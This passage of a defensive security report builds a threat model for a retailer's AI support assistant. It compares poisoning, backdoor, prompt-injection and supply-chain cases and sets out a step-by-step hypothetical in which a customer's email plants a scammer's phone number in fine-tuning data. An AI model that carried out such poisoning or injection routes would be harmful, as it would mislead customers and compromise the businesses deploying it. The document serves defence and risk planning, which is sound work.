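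## The cases compared in one worked threat model

The retailer's team can use the catalogues to find routes into the support assistant, but its time is limited, so it also has to decide which routes deserve most of its effort. The cases can help with that decision because they differ widely in what the attacker needed and how long the harm took to appear.

### Ten cases side by side

| Case | Access the attacker needed | Point of entry | Delay before harm | Who could have noticed | Control that would have helped | Evidence |
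|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text or images planted on the web | A few expired domains, or the ability to post comments | Pretraining data | Until someone trains a model on it | Whoever builds the dataset | Hashes for images, separate filtering of comments | Experiment |
| Backdoor that runs a command | Up to 0.1% of the corpus | Pretraining data | Until the trigger reaches the finished agent | Whoever builds the corpus, with difficulty | Checking each command before it runs | Experiment |
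| Poisoned recordings of an agent | A web page that the recorded agent visits | Post-training data | Until the next agent is trained and meets the hidden text | The developer | Checking recordings for actions nobody asked for | Experiment |
| Backdoored weights | The ability to fine-tune and publish a model | Weights | Until the trigger appears | A buyer with a scanner, if the trigger is a fixed string | A scan, plus limits on actions | Experiment |
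| Mir2k models | A free Hugging Face account | Model file and chat template | Days | Anyone who compared the new template with the old one | Pinning a reviewed version, using one's own template | Incident, infections unknown |
| Fake Privacy Filter | A free Hugging Face account | Start-up script | None once the script runs | A user who read the script | Refusing scripts from unknown publishers | Incident, infections unknown |
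| LiteLLM, March | Credentials stolen through Trivy | Package index | Almost none after installation | Security researchers | Waiting a few days to update | Incident |
| LiteLLM, October | A key left in a public file | Release process | Almost none after installation | LiteLLM, which had listed the key for revocation | Revoking the key | Incident |
| PoisonedRAG | The ability to add a few passages | Knowledge base | Until someone asks the question | Anyone who checks the answer | Answering from approved pages | Experiment |
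| EchoLeak | One email | Mailbox | Until the employee asks Copilot a question | Microsoft | Less access while reading strangers' text | Demonstration on a real product |

In all four incidents, the attackers delivered ordinary malware and needed only a free account or someone else's credentials. None of the attacks relied on anything a model had learned.

Waiting before using a new release can stop some attacks but can fail if the attacker also delays. A few days' wait would have kept LiteLLM's malware off the retailer's servers. For the first Mir2k model, whether a week's wait would have helped depends on the upload date, which is disputed. Düzgün dates the upload to 22 November, so the week would have ended on the 29th, after the repository had been disabled. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* gives 14 November, so the week would have ended on the 21st, when the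 template was still clean and the trojan had not been discovered.

The October attack on LiteLLM took much longer to prepare than to carry out. By the dates in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, 147 days passed between the leak of the key and the malicious release, and during that time only LiteLLM was well placed to stop the attack. IT-Administrator reports that the official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean, so anyone who reviewed it after the release would have found nothing. Help Net Security reports that the attacker also used an engineer's account to delete the records of the release.

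Victims of the fake Privacy Filter may also have had little evidence to find. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the malware's scheduled task deleted itself, so nothing would start again after a reboot. An employee who became suspicious the next day might see nothing wrong with the computer, even though the malware had already stolen its passwords.

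### The completed threat model

To complete the threat model, the team traces the authorship of each input back to an outsider or to an employee whose account an outsider could steal. The original table of components had nine rows. In the new table, the downloaded model takes up three rows, because different people can change the corpus, the files and the weights. The table also adds the embedding model, the cache and the log store. It omits the mail sender, because that component only sends data out, and the limits on it appear as controls.

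| Input | Who can write to it | Attack and effect | Main control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Any customer | Jailbreaks and overuse, leading to harmful text or a large bill | Lookups limited to the customer's own orders, a spending cap | Embarrassing answers |
| Pretraining corpus | Anyone whose pages or comments the publisher collected | A learned backdoor or false belief | Questions to the publisher, limits on actions | Unknown |
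| Model files | The publisher, anyone who breaks into its account or the hosting site | Malware, or instructions added by the template | A pinned and reviewed version, the retailer's own template | Something the reviewer missed |
| Weights | The publisher | A trained backdoor | A scan for fixed triggers, limits on actions | Triggers defined by meaning |
| Embedding model | Its publisher | Wrong passages ranked first | A pinned version, a set of test searches | Questions outside the test set |
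| Old tickets | Customers, employees, the assistant itself | False facts or bad habits learned in fine-tuning | Author labels, a limit per customer, tests after training | A few examples spread over many accounts |
| Proxy | Its maintainers, those of its packages and build tools, anyone with their credentials | Stolen keys, altered conversations | Delayed updates, a separate machine, restricted connections | A bad release that nobody spots during the wait |
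| Wiki | Employees, anyone whose text they paste, anyone with a stolen password | False policies, hidden instructions | A second person's approval for important pages | An error that convinces both people |
| Customer emails | Anyone who knows the address | False facts, hidden instructions | Search limited to the sender's own conversation | Forged senders, later reuse of the text |
| Order records | Customers, through names, addresses and delivery notes | Hidden instructions | Actions limited to that customer's orders | A misleading reply |
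| Cache | Anyone whose text shaped a stored answer | A false answer that outlives its source | A record of each answer's sources | Sources missing from the record |
| Log store | Anyone whose text passes through the proxy | Leaked keys, poisoned text if the logs become training data | Removal of keys, few readers, no automatic reuse | Keys in an unexpected format |
| Prompt assembly | The retailer's developers, plus everyone above whose text it joins | Instructions mixed with data | Code review, approval of actions outside the model | An insider |

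The retailer's defenses are weakest in the pretraining row, since it can only ask the publisher questions and limit what the finished model can do. Writing "unknown" in the last column is better than inventing a low number.

The model-file row needs a rule for files that a scan flags. Düzgün's scanner can write a cleaned copy of a GGUF file that keeps the original weights, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The retailer should still discard a model like Mir2k's, because removing the trojan gives no reason to trust weights from the same publisher.

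Some rows also depend on each other. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a search index works only with the embedding model that produced its vectors, and that no package manager enforces the match. If an engineer updates one without the other, the assistant retrieves worse passages and no error appears. The retailer should pin the two together, partly so that it doesn't mistake a mismatch for an attack.

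### An email that becomes training data

The table still treats each input separately, but an attacker can exploit interactions between inputs. For example, a customer could email the retailer to say that the number for refunds has changed, give a scammer's number, and ask for written confirmation.

1. The indexing program stores the email in the archive, where only conversations with that customer can search it.
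2. The customer opens the chat and asks the assistant to confirm what the email says. The assistant retrieves the email and repeats the number in its reply.
3. An employee turns the conversation into a ticket, pastes in the assistant's reply and closes it.
4. Months later, the retailer fine-tunes the next version of the assistant on its closed tickets. The false number is now in the retailer's half of the conversation, as an example of a good answer.
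5. The new assistant gives the number to other customers, who have never been near the email.

This path is hypothetical, but it overcomes the obstacle that a customer writes only half of a ticket, because the assistant writes the other half. nccdavid notes a precedent in Microsoft's chatbot Tay, where malicious messages from some users caused it to produce malicious replies to others.

A company with separate lists for data, models and retrieval could check every step and still approve the whole path.

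| List | What the team checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Who can retrieve the email | Only its sender, so it seems unable to harm anyone else |
| Data | Whether the tickets came unchanged from the company's own system | They did |
| Models | The downloaded model's hash, and a scan for backdoors | Both are fine, because the poison arrives during fine-tuning |

Each result is correct, but in the first row the team wrongly assumed that the email would stay in the archive. A diagram with arrows from the archive to the tickets and from the tickets to the training data would make the mistake obvious.

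To estimate the effort involved, suppose the false number takes as many examples as the data leak in Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service test, where 100 poisoned examples were enough. If the assistant repeats the number 60% of the time and half of all tickets end up in the training set, the attacker needs

100 / (0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 333 emails

or slightly less than one a day for a year. The percentages are invented and a false fact may be easier or harder to plant than a data leak, but the attack would clearly not require a large organisation.

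The easiest defence is to replace every phone number, price and web address in the tickets with a placeholder before training, because the assistant should look those up rather than remember them. For other claims, the retailer can label each passage with its original author and keep that label whenever someone copies the text, so a reply that repeats a customer's claim still counts as the customer's text. The retailer could also use at most five tickets per customer, so the attacker would need 20 accounts instead of one. After training, the team should ask the new model about refunds without connecting it to the knowledge base, to see what it has learned.

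The labels would also help after an attack. Cesarano and Monperrus use the image dataset LAION-5B to show what happens without them. In 2023, researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in it and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could do this automatically because no software linked the dataset to those models. The retailer would have the same problem on a smaller scale if it found the customer's email but couldn't tell which versions of the assistant were trained on it.

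Attacks can also start in software and reach data. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta froze its AI data work after the March attack on LiteLLM put training secrets at risk. A threat model that listed LiteLLM only under "software" would have missed that risk.

### The case for listing every surface

Some practitioners would have the retailer list every surface first, because the team can't rank a route it hasn't thought of or limit a component it doesn't know is running. The team also found the path from email to training data by tracing inputs back to the people who wrote them, and it would not have learned of that path from any incident report.

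Working through a list of possible attacks is more reliable than relying on intuition about which ones matter. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Data poisoning came first with ten votes. Attacks on the supply chain and on software dependencies got none, although both were on the list the organisations were shown. The votes add up to 29, even though each organisation was supposed to choose one attack. Six years later, attackers used both the supply chain and software dependencies to hit LiteLLM's users.

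The trouble is that the list has no natural end. Cesarano and Monperrus measured 48 open-source projects that together could make up an AI system, from data collection to the servers that answer requests. These projects declared 4,664 dependencies, which brought in others until there were 11,508 packages. The whole stack had about 392 million lines of code, and for each line in the chosen projects there were nearly four in packages that came with them. If an engineer spent only five minutes on each package, the review would take

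11,508 × 5 / 60 = 959 hours

or about 24 working weeks, and many of the packages would have changed by the end. The retailer uses only part of such a stack, but its own list would still be long.

The best way to keep the list of packages manageable is to group them by what they can reach. Everything installed on the proxy's machine can read the same keys, so one row can cover a thousand packages. The team needs a new row only when a component has different access or when data crosses a trust boundary. This works only if the team also includes tools that run elsewhere, such as Trivy in LiteLLM's release pipeline.

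The retailer can also shorten the list by using less software. The Decoder reports that after the March attack, Nvidia's Jim Fan recommended lean, custom-built programs over long chains of dependencies. That is good advice for a simple proxy that forwards requests to one model. For most other components, the retailer would probably introduce more flaws than it avoided by writing its own.

### The case for ranking by attacks seen in practice

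Others would start with what attackers actually do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics against systems that contain machine learning. Much of the research assumes instead that attackers compute gradients, which in this setting show how to change an input to change the model's answer.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no attack that had used gradients. A security company gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that had left its phishing detector uncertain. Most were simply unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

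Apruzzese and colleagues give an economic explanation. They reason that an attacker takes the route that needs the least money and effort, so a defender should address the most likely attacks first. They also complain that researchers measure both badly. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution. The third-place team used 608 but submitted first, so a real criminal might well prefer its method.

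In 2020, a security analyst interviewed by Kumar and colleagues called attacks on machine learning futuristic and said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box". The 2026 incidents mostly support that view. The attackers in the LiteLLM, Mir2k and fake Privacy Filter incidents stole keys or uploaded malware, and a researcher quoted by ITPro said TeamPCP did the same across five software platforms. For the retailer, the analyst's remark is a better guide than the ten votes for poisoning. Even in the experiments, gradients added little, since PoisonedRAG worked about as well when the attacker simply copied the customer's question.

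A ranking based on known attacks, however, is always out of date. A company that ranked threats by AI incidents in early 2024 would have had no reason to worry about EchoLeak. Such a ranking also leaves out attacks that defenders are bad at detecting. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that real attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a 2026 paper on systems that detect network intrusions, still relies on their finding that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks.

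Their own emphasis on cost answers the first weakness well. If the retailer ranks attacks by cost as well as frequency, a malicious email comes near the top, even though nobody is known to have stolen data from Copilot with one, because it costs nothing to send and the attacker can try repeatedly. By the same reasoning, an attacker is unlikely to poison half a million documents to steal from one retailer.

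### Whether silence about pretraining attacks means they are rare

Cost doesn't fully answer the second weakness. No criminal is known to have planted a backdoor through pretraining data, but whether that is reassuring depends on how likely anyone would be to notice. If attackers have carried out n attacks, and defenders discover each one with independent probability d, the chance that all of them remain unknown is

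(1 − d)^n

If defenders discovered 90% of attacks, they would miss both of two attacks only 1% of the time, so having no known attacks would be good evidence that there had been hardly any. If they discovered only 1%, there would still be a 5% chance that they had missed all of 298 attacks.

For malicious packages, d is probably high, as the quick discovery of LiteLLM's October release suggests. It is probably very low for pretraining data. Hu and colleagues note that ordinary capability tests don't reveal their backdoor. The trigger may not have appeared since the model's release, and if an agent did run a strange command, its owner would be more likely to blame a web page the agent had just read than a document in the training corpus.

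The silence is therefore weak evidence that pretraining backdoors are rare. A better reason to think so is that criminals have easier options, and the experiments suggest that a useful backdoor takes far more than 250 documents. This argument applies to thieves, who want quick results. It is less convincing for a government willing to wait years, and the Pravda network already publishes enough text for such an attack. Propaganda, unlike a backdoor, also doesn't need a trigger or an exact command to have some effect. The retailer can reasonably put pretraining attacks low on its list, as long as it remembers that it did so because they are difficult and reconsiders if someone publishes an easier method.

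### The case for assuming a compromise

The third approach doesn't require the retailer to know how the attacker got in. An engineer whom Kumar and colleagues interviewed put it this way: "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?" nccdavid's advice to treat the model as a potential attacker follows the same reasoning. Hu and colleagues reach a similar position. They argue that filters for pretraining data would need to catch nearly every poisoned document, and that since nobody can guarantee clean data, checking what the agent does is more practical.

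In the completed threat model, limiting order lookups and outgoing emails is attractive because an attacker then gains much less through any of eight different routes: the chat window, the corpus, the chat template, the weights, the tickets, the wiki, the emails or the order records. The limits also reduce the harm from attacks through these routes that nobody has invented yet.

The checks don't help if the attacker controls the software that enforces them, as happened with LiteLLM's release process in October. The retailer should therefore run them on a different machine from the proxy, under an account that neither the proxy nor the model can use. This approach still needs at least a short list of the components the checks depend on.

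### When the harm is a wrong answer

A more serious objection is that an assistant can do harm without taking any unusual action. nccdavid describes a design that resembles CaMeL in that a separate model without important access reads the untrusted text. The model that talks to the user leaves a placeholder in its reply, and ordinary software replaces it with the other model's summary. nccdavid says that a successful attack could then affect only the text shown to the user. That is still enough for an attacker who wants to give the user a scammer's phone number.

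nccdavid also mentions a real case. Reddit users pretended to be excited about "Glorbo", a character they had made up for the game World of Warcraft, and an automated news site published an article about it. The model had permission to write articles, and it wrote one. Limits on its tools would have changed nothing, although an editor who had to approve each article might have caught the mistake.

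The retailer can still limit some answers much as it can limit actions. It could reverse nccdavid's placeholder, so that the model writes "refund number" in a marked field and ordinary software fills in the phone number from an approved record. The software would block any reply that contained another phone number. This works whether the false number came from an email, a ticket or the weights, because the model no longer supplies the number. But the assistant couldn't pass on a courier's number until an employee had added it to the approved records.

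The method suits facts that the retailer can keep in a table, such as numbers, prices and deadlines. It can't catch a false claim in ordinary words, such as a statement that customers may throw away a faulty heater and still get a refund. For questions about safety or large sums, the assistant could show the approved policy page or hand the customer to an employee. For a factory in which a model decides when to stop the machines, nccdavid similarly suggests that engineers can add fixed checks for conditions they already know to be dangerous, in case the model gets it wrong. Neither measure covers a danger that nobody has written down.

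Some wrong answers will get through, so the retailer also needs to find the people who received them. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend tagging each response with the versions of the model, prompt template and search index that produced it. If the retailer also stored the retrieved passages, it could search for every answer based on the attacker's email and contact the customers who received them. This could prevent many of the later losses, though not the first.

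### Dividing the effort

None of the three approaches works well alone, but they don't need equal time. If the retailer's team had ten working days, it could spend two tracing the inputs and drawing the arrows between them. It could spend five on the limits on lookups, emails and inserted facts, which help against the most routes. The last three could go to defending against attacks that criminals have already used, by pinning the model files, delaying updates, moving the proxy to its own machine and practising how to replace its keys. Finishing this work would probably help more than adding other tasks.

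The company that published the retailer's model should spend much more of its time than the retailer on the corpus and the training process, because it controls both. It can't restrict what thousands of strangers allow the model to do or recall the copies they have downloaded.
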